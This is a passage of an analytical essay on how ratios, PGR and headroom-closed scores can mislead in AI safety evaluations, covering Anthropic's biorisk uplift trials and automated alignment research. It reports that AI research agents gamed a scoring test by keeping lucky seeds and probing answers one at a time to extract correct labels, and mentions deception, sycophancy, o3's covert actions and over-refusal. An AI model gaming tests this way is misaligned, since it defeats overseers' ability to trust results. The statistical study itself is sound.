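People using the model could have reached the lower threshold, but the score they needed depended on the score of the control group, which didn't use the model. The table shows what would have happened if the control group had scored differently and the people with Opus 4 had still scored 63%.

| Control score | Score needed for a ratio of 2.8 | Score needed for a ratio of 5 | Largest possible ratio | Opus 4's ratio |
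|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 50% | 10 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 56% | 100% | 5 | 3.2 |
| 22.5% | 63% | impossible | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 25% (actual) | 70% | impossible | 4 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 84% | impossible | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 40% | impossible | impossible | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Opus 4 would have exceeded the acceptable limit if the control score had been below 22.5%. In a control group of nine, one person scoring about 23 points lower would have reduced the average enough for that to happen. The same 63% would have counted as a significant additional risk if the control score had been 10%. If it had been 40%, no model could have exceeded even the acceptable limit.

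The difference also depends on the control group's score, but less than the ratio does. If the control score fell from 25% to 10%, the difference would grow by 39%, from 38 to 53 percentage points, while the ratio would grow by 150%.

The control score depends partly on the rubric. If the graders had added an easy item that gave everyone 10 more points, the scores would have been 35% and 73%, and the ratio would have fallen to 2.1 while the difference stayed at 38 points. Rubrics do change between trials. Anthropic reports a ratio of 1.53 for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, based on grades from an updated version of the rubric.

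The control score also depends on the tools the control group can use. Anthropic says it measures success relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. If the control group's search engine began to include good AI answers, the group's score would rise, and every model's ratio would fall even though the models hadn't changed.

A control group that performs well can leave almost no room for a model to help. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory tasks. The pilot found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without the model. Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way.

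### Fieller's interval

A single participant could have moved the ratio across the safety threshold, so the ratio needs a confidence interval. The method used earlier for OpenAI and Apollo's thirtyfold fall in covert actions relies on event counts, but this ratio compares averages of graded scores. The standard method for a ratio of two means is Fieller's interval.

The method tests one possible value of the ratio at a time. If the true ratio were 3, the assisted group's true mean minus three times the control group's true mean would be zero. In the trial, this difference is 63 − 3 × 25, or −12 points. If each mean had a standard error of 4.3 points, the difference would have a standard error of √(4.3² + 3² × 4.3²), or about 14 points. A difference of −12 could easily arise by chance, so 3 belongs in the interval. For a ratio of 5, the difference is −62 points with a standard error of 22,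 which is too far from zero to be plausible.

The 95% interval contains every value r that passes this test:

|m₁ − r m₀| ≤ 1.96 √(SE₁² + r² SE₀²),

where m₁ and m₀ are the means of the assisted and control groups and SE₁ and SE₀ are their standard errors. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in r, whose two solutions are usually the ends of the interval. Testing each r turns a question about a ratio into a question about a single mean. Von Luxburg and Franz (2009), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, carry out the same reduction geometrically and extend it to other kinds of data.

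The interval is lopsided, and one quantity determines by how much:

g = (1.96 × SE₀/m₀)².

The midpoint of the interval is the measured ratio divided by 1 − g, so the interval extends further above the measured ratio than below it. If g is 1 or more, the control group's mean is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the interval has no upper limit. Statsig, a company that sells software for online experiments, checks g before calculating the interval. Statsig's *Fieller Intervals* recommends the method over a common approximation because it stays reliable with small samples and noisy denominators.

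Koschat (1987), in *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution*, proved that any procedure that covers the true ratio of two normally distributed means as often as it should must sometimes give an unlimited interval. Within a large class of sensible procedures, only Fieller's has exactly the right coverage.

### What "± 13%" could mean

Anthropic doesn't say what the figures after the ± signs represent in its account of the trial. They could be standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores varied, or they could measure the uncertainty of the means. The table gives 95% intervals under each interpretation, assuming nine people per group.

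| Meaning of ± | Opus 4, difference | Opus 4, ratio | Sonnet 4, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 26 to 50 points | 1.8 to 3.9 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 20 to 56 points | 1.6 to 5.4 | 1.0 to 3.6 |
| Standard error | 2 to 74 points | about 1, with no upper limit | 0.6, with no upper limit |

These intervals are approximate because they treat the means as normally distributed. For the first reading, a stricter calculation for such small groups uses 2.12 instead of 1.96, which raises the upper end of the Opus 4 interval from 3.9 to 4.1.

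The last reading is unlikely. With nine people, a standard error of 13 points implies a standard deviation of 39 points. That is close to the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 100% that average 25%, so nearly everyone in the control group would have had to score close to 0 or close to 100%.

Another result in the same card favors reading the ± as half the width of a 95% interval. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% ± 0.30% of harmful requests in a test that used tens of thousands of prompts for each model. The ± there can't be a standard deviation, which would be about 12 points for a yes-or-no outcome at that rate. With 10,000 independent prompts, the standard error would be 0.12 points and half the width of a 95% interval would be 0.24 points, which is closer to the published 0.30. But a different team at Anthropic ran that test and may have followed a different convention.

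How the ± figures are read matters most for Sonnet 4, whose interval is entirely below 2.8 if they are standard deviations but not if they are half-widths. Opus 4's interval includes 2.8 on every reading, so this trial alone could not show that its true ratio was acceptable.

As with the covert actions, most of the uncertainty in these ratios comes from the smaller of the two figures, here the control group's mean. On the first reading, the control group accounts for about 86% of the squared relative error in Opus 4's ratio. Adding 27 people to the control group, for a total of 36, would narrow the interval from 1.8–3.9 to 2.0–3.2. Adding 27 people to the Opus 4 group instead would narrow it only to 1.9–3.8.

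### How Anthropic used the result

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, so a mechanical reading would have classed the model as acceptable. Anthropic instead called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", the level of risk that requires its stricter safeguards. It applied those safeguards as a precautionary and provisional measure, without having determined that Opus 4 had reached that level. The width of the interval supports that caution. Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary safeguards.

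The trial was also only one of ten biological risk evaluations that Ho and Berg counted in the card. Several of the others had fixed thresholds and no control group. On two automated tests, a score below 50% would rule out the higher risk and a score above 80% would indicate it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other, with up to five attempts on each. On a set of 33 questions, it did better than experts on 17, well short of the threshold of 27. Outside experts also questioned the models at length, and the final decision belonged to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Ho and Berg criticized the company for disclosing so little about the trial, but considered the stricter safeguards largely justified.

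Every participant in the trial, with or without a model, produced a plan with at least one critical failure. The share of plans free of critical failures was therefore zero in every group, so the ratio between those shares is undefined. This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because if nine people used Opus 4, zero out of nine is compatible with a true share as high as 28%.

### From ratios to counts of critical failures

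Six months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a different trial, with PhD-level participants, as part of its tests for the next level of risk. This time Anthropic stated in advance that it would treat either a ratio above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 as an important signal. The group with Opus 4.5 averaged 66.8%, with a ratio of 1.97 and 5.8 critical failures.

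Dividing 66.8% by 1.97 gives a control score of about 33.9%, so the highest possible ratio was 2.9 and the threshold of 2 could be reached. According to a later card, ten people used the model and 11 were in the control group. If one of the ten had scored about 10 points higher, or one of the 11 about 6 points lower, the ratio would have reached 2.

Anthropic compared Opus 4.5 with two earlier models. The control scores below follow from the published averages and ratios.

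| Model | Assisted score | Implied control score | Difference | Ratio | Mean critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 30.5% | 9.8 points | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Opus 4 | 49.8% | 27.4% | 22.4 points | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 33.9% | 32.9 points | 1.97 | 5.8 |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the ratio rose by 8%, from 1.82 to 1.97, while the difference rose by 47%. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two, and the extra time helped the control group as well. If Anthropic had used the earlier control group, Opus 4.5's ratio would have been 2.44, above the threshold. Anthropic was right not to do this, since it would have attributed the effect of the two extra days to the model. But the two trials' actual ratios aren't fully comparable either, because a higher control score lowers the maximum possible ratio.

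Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not reached the next level of risk, but wrote that this was less clear than it would have liked. It called both thresholds highly conservative because even one critical failure would probably make a plan unworkable.

By 2026 Anthropic no longer set a threshold for the ratio. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it set only one benchmark for a trial of this kind, an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. The 12 people who used the model averaged 4.3, far too many to meet the benchmark. The previous November, when the threshold was 4.5, the same result would have counted as an important signal. Anthropic justified the new benchmark by noting that the task has a known, published solution.

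The ratio might also have exceeded the old threshold. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives mean scores taken from a chart of 27% for the control group and 68% for five runs in which the model worked as an agent, a ratio of 2.5. But the old threshold applied to people using a model, and the agent's runs scored in the upper half of the human results.

A count of failures has the advantage of not depending on a control group, but it still depends on the participants and how much time they have. People with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, compared with the 5.6 that the same card gives for the older Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.6 group had three days for the 16-hour task instead of four. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

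If a single critical failure ruins a plan, the average number of failures can also hide how many people succeed. Suppose eight of ten people make two critical failures each and the other two make one each. The average is 1.8, and nobody succeeds. The average would also be 1.8 if one person made all 18 failures, but the other nine would succeed. The share of plans with no critical failures is therefore more informative in such cases. For Mythos Preview it was 0 of 12, which is compatible with a true share of up to 22%.

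Under the new version of its safety policy, Anthropic also puts less emphasis on whether one test rules a risk in or out and more on an overall assessment. It acknowledges in the Mythos Preview card that its conclusions "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". To measure uplift, for example, more than a dozen experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which describes a model that saves an expert meaningful time.

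Anthropic ran no uplift trials for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company may omit such trials for models that don't advance the frontier of capability, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Anthropic based its decision on automated tests and a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. It had judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

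On the automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was less capable in this area, partly because of the models' results on a long research task. Each model had 24 hours to produce 30 protein designs. Mythos 5 attempted the task once and delivered all 30, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in the other. Anthropic notes that it has not run these experiments at scale.

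## Gap recovered and headroom closed in automated alignment research

Anthropic's uplift ratio divided one group's score by another's, but researchers who develop training methods often use a normalized score instead. In 2026, two studies involving Anthropic researchers used such scores to show that AI agents can do alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. The first measured performance gap recovered (PGR), and the second measured headroom closed. Both scores divide by the difference between a floor and a ceiling, so they become unstable when that difference is small.

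### A teacher, a student and a ceiling

People may one day have to train AI systems on tasks where they can't reliably judge the answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a team at OpenAI studied a version of this problem with a small model in the human's place. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect teaching. PGR combines the three accuracies:

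PGR = (student − weak)/(ceiling − weak).

A student that only matches its weak teacher has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and one that does as well as a copy of itself trained on correct answers has a PGR of 1.

On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On data that OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT's reward model to predict which of two replies people will prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. In the conference version of the paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) plot those accuracies on a chart that runs from 60% to 72%, so 10% of the gap is at most about 1.2 percentage points.

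An experiment on image recognition shows how PGR and accuracy can disagree. An older vision model, AlexNet, taught two stronger ones.

| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Gain over teacher | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 41.5% |

ViT-B/8 gained nearly twice as many points, but its PGR is lower because it had a much larger gap to close. PGR suits the team's question of how much of a model's ability weak teaching can bring out, but someone who wants the most accurate model would choose ViT-B/8.

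PGR can also fall without any student getting worse. On chess puzzles, PGR decreased as the students got larger. With the smallest teachers, the students' accuracy stayed roughly flat, so a higher ceiling is enough to lower PGR. If a teacher scores 20% and a student scores 35%, PGR is 0.5 with a ceiling of 50% and 0.25 with a ceiling of 80%.

Burns and colleagues write that a student's performance will "typically" lie between the teacher's and the ceiling, and that PGRs were "almost universally positive". They give no rule for cases where the gap between teacher and ceiling is close to zero or negative. They mention datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on correct answers, which could put the ceiling below the teacher. For the language tasks they report the median PGR, which limits the influence of any one extreme value.

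### When the gap is close to zero

Suppose a teacher scores 70% and its student 71.5%. The table shows how the PGR depends on the measured ceiling.

| Measured ceiling | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 2 points | 0.75 |
| 71% | 1 point | 1.5 |
| 70% | 0 points | undefined |
| 69.5% | −0.5 points | −3 |

The student beats its teacher by 1.5 points in every row. The lower ceilings could arise by chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 72% has a standard error of 1.4 points. It would score 71% or less in about one test in four, and 69.5% or less in about one in 25. The same errors have little effect on the PGR when the gap between teacher and ceiling is wide. If the teacher scored 50%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR would again be 0.75, and measuring the ceiling 2.5 points too low would raise it only to 0.80.

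A negative PGR therefore means that either the student or the ceiling did worse than the teacher. If both did, the two minus signs cancel. A student at 69% with a teacher at 70% and a ceiling of 69.5% has a PGR of 2, which looks like an extraordinary success. When the ceiling is below the teacher, PGR also ranks students in reverse, because every gain in accuracy lowers the score.

Later studies contain examples of both kinds. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image models on pictures with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of them the student was less accurate than its teacher, so those negative scores reflect a real failure. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the teacher beats the ceiling, and leaves those cells blank in its results table. In the same table, one ceiling model solved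 only 7.4% of the problems on a school mathematics test, so the gap there was at most 7.4 percentage points. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) uses accuracy in the main text and reports PGR in an appendix, but finds that the variation in PGR between teachers does not "provide meaningful insights". Other papers, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), still use PGR as a standard measure.

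Published error bars can understate the problem. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), one student has an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042, with a ceiling of 0.898. These figures imply that the teacher scored about 0.686, which makes the gap 0.212. Dividing 0.009 by 0.212 gives 0.042, so the error bar on the PGR appears to treat the teacher and the ceiling as exact. If each of them also had an error of 0.009, the error on the PGR would be about 0.052. Had the gap been a single percentage point, the student's error alone would have become 0.9. (A full interval needs Fieller's method, adjusted because the teacher's score appears in both the numerator and the denominator.)

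### AI agents against two researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, looked for better ways to train a student from a weak teacher's labels. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

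The size of this improvement depends on the scale. The agents' PGR was 4.2 times the researchers', and the unrecovered part of the gap shrank 26-fold, from 0.77 to 0.03. The difference of 0.74 would be 7.4 percentage points of accuracy if the gap were 10 points wide, or 22 points if it were 30. The text of the post gives results as PGR without the underlying accuracies, although the team has released its code and data. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, so chance accuracy was 50%. The teacher did better than chance, so the gap was less than 50 points and the agents' advantage over the researchers was less than 37 points.

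The researchers chose the two models because there was a "substantial performance gap" between them, the teacher did better than chance, and both models were small enough for fast experiments. Choosing a wide gap was sensible because it keeps the denominator away from zero, but a result from such a pair may not carry over to a pair with a narrow gap.

On a single test with a fixed teacher and ceiling, PGR ranks methods exactly as accuracy does, as long as the gap is positive, so the agents lead the researchers on either measure. Selection is a more serious concern, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. This turned the test set into what the researchers call "a validation set". Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others changed their answer to one question at a time and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct answer.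 Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

A narrow gap magnifies the effect of luck on PGR. Suppose a student's accuracy has a standard error of 1 point. The best of 100 equally good runs will score about 2.5 points above their average. That adds 0.125 to PGR when the gap is 20 points, and 0.5 when the gap is 5 points.

The researchers also applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding tests that the agents had not used in their search. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about double the human result. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. The best method's PGR was twice as high on mathematics, but the method may have added more points on coding. If the gap were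 10 points on mathematics and 30 on coding, it would have added 9.4 points on mathematics and 14.1 on coding.

The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. On Sonnet 4, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they did not draw out a strong enough signal from the larger model, and note that they tried only one simple way to do this. Reporting the result in points makes it clear that the improvement was small. As a PGR, the same half point would be 0.025 if the gap were 20 points and 0.5 if the gap were one point.

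### Headroom closed is a relative fall in failures

The second study, from August 2026, covers more kinds of behavior. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods for a small open model, and each method had about 30 minutes on one processor. Three to five benchmarks measured the failure, and the score on each was the headroom closed:

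headroom closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. The metric resembles PGR, but its ceiling is fixed instead of measured.

If the score is the share of trials in which the model behaves well, the failure rate is one minus the score. The numerator, score − baseline, is then the old failure rate minus the new one, and the denominator is the old failure rate. So

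headroom closed = 1 − (new failure rate)/(old failure rate).

On a single benchmark, headroom closed is therefore the relative fall in failures, or one minus a ratio. By this measure, the training that cut o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4% closed 97% of the headroom. (When a score is not a simple share of trials, the formula gives the relative fall in its distance from perfect.)

As with any ratio of failure rates, the effect of a fixed number of points depends on the baseline.

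| Baseline score | Gaining 1 point | Losing 2 points | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.02 | −0.04 | −1 |
| 90% | +0.10 | −0.20 | −9 |
| 98% | +0.50 | −1.00 | −49 |

A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the failure rate, from 2% to 4%, which is why it counts as a full unit. A fall from 50% to 48% raises the failure rate only from 50% to 52%, a relative increase of 4%.

Chen and colleagues limited this problem by pairing a failure with a model only if the model's baseline on every safety benchmark was below 0.9, so that there was room to improve. A one-percentage-point change in a benchmark score therefore never changes the fraction of headroom closed by more than about 0.10. The baseline also had to be above 0.05, because a score near zero might mean that the model could not do the task at all. Each benchmark needed at least 25 examples, and the average was about 200.

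These limits still allow a lot of noise. With 200 examples and a baseline of 90%, the standard error of the baseline is 2.1 points, about a fifth of the headroom. With 25 examples it would be 6 points, or three fifths. If a trained model scores 92%, the fraction of headroom closed is 0.20 with a measured baseline of 90%, but it would be 0.33 with a baseline of 88% and −0.14 with one of 93%.

### What Atari games did to the average

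A study with several benchmarks also has to combine them. Researchers who train AI agents to play Atari games have long had this problem, because points in one game are not comparable with points in another. They use a human-normalized score, which *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as

(agent − random)/(human − random).

On the normalized scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives raw reference scores for Boxing of 0.1 for random play and 12.1 for the human, so every 12 points adds one unit. In Private Eye, one unit takes about 69,500 points. A small gap between the random and human scores matters most when an agent can score far above the human. The last column of this table follows from raw scores in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement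 Learning* (2018).

| Game | Random | Human | Agent | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 222.4 | 742.0 | 29,091 | 55.6 |
| Asterix | 210.0 | 8,503.3 | 342,016 | 41.2 |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1,719.5 | 2,946 | 1.7 |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 7,022 | 0.98 |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 160.7 | 86.5 | 0.46 |
| Asteroids | 719.1 | 47,388.7 | 2,898 | 0.05 |

The agent's mean over these six games is 16.7, although it scored below the human in three of them. Assault and Asterix account for 97% of the total, and the median is 1.35.

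The choice of average can change which agent scores higher. In *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025), R2D2 beats PPO on the mean, 6.31 to 4.47, but PPO wins on the median, 1.73 to 1.32, and on the interquartile mean, 1.90 to 1.55. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, has become common since Agarwal and colleagues recommended it in 2021. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it because the games Boxing, Breakout and Krull would inflate the mean. The paper also plots the share of runs that exceed each score, which shows the full spread of results.

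Some of these papers limit extreme values directly. *Random Latent Exploration* reports a version of the score bounded between 0 and 1. *Implicit Quantile Networks* measures an agent's remaining distance from human performance and caps it at 1 to handle Atari games where the human scored below random play. These games are equivalent to alignment experiments where the ceiling is below the teacher's score.

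### The geometric mean

The interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter of the results, so it suits safety tests poorly, because the worst results may matter most there. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions together and is therefore most sensitive to the lowest values. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have an ordinary mean of 0.60 but a geometric mean of 0.20. If any benchmark is at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero. They wanted this because it rewards only methods that improve every benchmark.

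The geometric rule prevented at least one misleading result. When the team had agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the headroom there, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the two other benchmarks in the usual set. The ordinary mean of the three is 20%, while the geometric rule gives zero. A zero doesn't mean that a method achieved nothing, since the same method closed 69.4% on a fourth benchmark.

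Under this rule, however, a few answers can determine the total. Suppose each of the three benchmarks has 200 questions and a baseline of 50%, so the untrained model fails 100 questions on each. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 then mean that training fixed 90 failures on each of the first two benchmarks and one on the third. Fixing one more failure on the third would raise the total from 0.20 to 0.25, and fixing none there would reduce it to zero. Fixing one more on the first would leave the total at 0.20.

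The geometric mean also depends on whether researchers count the failures that training removed or those that remain. In the same example, the remaining shares are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.99. Their geometric mean is 0.21, which suggests that training removed 79% of failures, while the geometric mean of the removed shares is 20%. With the ordinary mean, both methods show that training removed 60% of failures.

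The study's sycophancy results show how much the weakest benchmark can matter. In one experiment, the team restricted which parts of the training the agents could change. The study published fractions for two of the three benchmarks, and the third column below is calculated from the total.

| Allowed methods | Feedback test | Forum posts | Answer test (implied) | Geometric mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
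| Plain training, public data | 41.0% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 15% |
| Plain training, any data | 37.0% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 4.5% | 13% |
| Adding self-distillation | 61.9% | 12.9% | 8.2% | 18.7% | 28% |
| No restriction | 67.7% | 33.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 36% |

Self-distillation trains a model toward the outputs of a frozen copy of itself. The unrestricted agents did 4.4 times as well as agents limited to plain training on public data by the geometric mean and 2.4 times as well by the ordinary mean, though the ranking is the same on both. The lowest totals are very imprecise, because closing 1.5% of the headroom on a benchmark with 200 examples means fixing fewer than three answers. The researchers say that with one run per condition, they can't distinguish the 4.5% result from the 6.0% result.

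Zeros also complicate the comparison between agents and human researchers. The team collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, though some of those ideas may have improved most of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

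### 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy

The study's main chart gives the best total for each failure. The agents closed 82% of the headroom for deception and 26% for sycophancy. These figures don't show that sycophancy is about three times as hard to fix.

The percentages of headroom closed are shares of different amounts. Baselines could be anywhere from 5% to 90%, so closing 82% of the headroom on a benchmark could be a gain of anywhere from 8 to 78 points, and closing 26% could be a gain of 3 to 25 points. A method that closed 26% on one benchmark could therefore have prevented more failures per 100 trials than one that closed 82% on another.

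The two results also come from different models, Gemma-2-2B for deception and Qwen3.5-2B for sycophancy, because the researchers chose a model with plenty of room to improve for each failure. The benchmarks differ too. The sycophancy total is low mainly because of the answer test, where the best method closed only about 8% of the headroom, compared with 68% on the feedback test.

The sycophancy result also changed with how the agents searched, even with the same model and benchmarks. Over the first 150 scored methods, the original setup reached 23%. It reached 17% when the agents couldn't see one another's findings, and 29% when they had a prepared literature review but no internet access. Another run, which accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, reached 34%. The researchers caution that repeated runs of one setup can differ by more than the first three results differ from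 one another.

The percentages differ again in the team's audits, in which another AI model invents situations meant to provoke the failure and a judge scores the worst behavior from 1 (safest) to 10. The table converts the scores from the three-turn audits to headroom closed, with 1 as the perfect score. It covers the methods the researchers selected from the top of each ranking.

| Failure | Best total on benchmarks | Audit score before and after | Headroom closed in audit |
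|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 82% | 7.5, 5.7 | 28% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7, 2.1 | 86% |

On the benchmarks, the agents did about equally well on prompt injection and deception. In the audits, the prompt-injection method closed three times as much of the headroom as the deception method. Another deception method, from the bottom of the ranking, had a total just above zero, but its audit score of 8.1 was significantly worse than the score with no training. A small positive total is therefore weak evidence that a model has become safer.

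Headroom closed also leaves out side effects. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly reduced general ability, but their test could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points. For deception and four other failures, the reported method lowered the instruction-following score by 9.5 to 12 points. A model can also get a higher safety score by refusing more requests. In a separate experiment on one jailbreak benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the headroom, while accepted methods closed 29%.

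### Ten failures in one score

For larger models, the researchers combined ten kinds of harmful behavior in a single audit score. They decided that the plain geometric mean would not work, because a model that is already close to perfect on some behaviors has little room to improve on them, and one behavior left at its baseline would set the total to zero. (This describes a model that is already fairly safe better than the two open models in the experiment, whose average audit scores before training were 6.2 and 6.5.) The replacement takes the geometric mean over only the behaviors that improved, then multiplies it by the share that improved:

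score = (number improved/10) × (geometric mean of the improved fractions).

This removes the sudden drop to zero, but a model that gets very slightly worse on one behavior can now outscore an otherwise identical model that gets very slightly better. Suppose a method closes 20% of the headroom on nine behaviors and leaves the tenth unchanged or very slightly worse. Its score is 0.9 × 0.20, or 0.18. If it instead closed 0.1% of the headroom on the tenth, all ten would count as improved, and the score would fall to 0.12. It would have to close about 7% on the tenth to get back to 0.18. The researchers reject any model that gets significantly worse on a behavior, but this rule doesn't apply to declines within the noise.

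For GLM-4-32B, one of the two open models, the best accepted method scored 21.6%. It improved all ten behaviors, closing between 9% and 54% of the headroom on each, with an ordinary mean of 25%. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92, or 1.28 points on the ten-point scale. A method that scored 48% failed the check for excessive refusals.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. These two percentages are easier to compare than those for deception and sycophancy, because they share a baseline, a ceiling and an audit. But Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions against that audit and kept the best, so its 65% probably includes some luck.

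## What the cases share and how comparisons should be reported

Each of the eight published figures combines two measurements into one number, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell how common the behavior was to begin with. The table lists both measurements where the researchers published them, and gives the same result on another scale.

| Comparison | Published figure | Rates or scores behind it | On another scale | Main problem |
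|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3, before and after training | About a thirtyfold fall | 13.0%, 0.4% | −12.6 points | Few events after training |
| Hijacking of DeepSeek and US agents | 12 times more likely | Not published | Unknown | Missing baseline that shifts with the choice of US models |
| Refusals by Anthropic's models, enzyme design and structure prediction | 45.5 times more likely | 83.6%, 10.1% | Ratio of 8.3 for refusals, 5.5 for answers | Odds read as a ratio, which also changes when the outcome is relabeled |
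| Approval of users' actions by AI and by people | 49% more often | 87.4%, 39.1% (requests for advice) | Ratio of 2.2 | Percentage points written as a percentage |
| Persuasion by GPT-4 and by people | 81.2% higher odds | 64.4% of untied pairs | 14.4 points above an even chance | Share misreported as "64.4% more persuasive" |
| Effect of goal conflict on unsanctioned behavior | A factor of about 1.5 | 21% overall | +7.5 points from that baseline | Order of effects depends on the scale |
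| Uplift from Claude Opus 4 | Ratio of 2.53, with a limit of 2.8 | 63%, 25% | 38 points | Ceiling of 4 on the ratio |
| AI agents and human researchers | PGR of 0.97 against 0.23 | Accuracies not in the post | Less than 37 points of accuracy | Unstable when the gap is narrow |

The results on refusals, sycophancy and persuasion were misleading mainly because of their wording, which anyone with the underlying figures can easily correct. The thirtyfold fall and the uplift ratio needed more data rather than better wording, because a handful of events or nine people are too few to estimate a ratio precisely. The extra data was needed mainly in the condition with the smaller figure.

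In other cases, more data would not help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks above GLM-5 by Youden's J and below it by the ratio of refusal rates, and knowing the four rates exactly would not change that. The UK AI Security Institute's trend toward greater sensitivity to goal conflict could also look different in percentage points. Researchers can settle these disagreements between measures only by deciding which question they want to answer.

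### Matching the statistic to the question

| Question | Statistic | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How many more incidents should users expect? | Difference | How closely the test resembles real use |
| By what factor did a rare failure become rarer? | Ratio | Number of events in the rarer condition |
| How does one factor affect behavior in tests with different baselines? | Odds ratio | The change in the rate from a typical baseline |
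| How much of the possible improvement did a method achieve? | Normalized score | Floor, ceiling and raw gain |

Medical researchers don't fully agree on whether the difference or the ratio matters more. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021* favors differences and describes odds ratios as harder to interpret than ratios of rates. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* points out that relative measures tend to stay more stable when the baseline changes and so carry over better to new settings.

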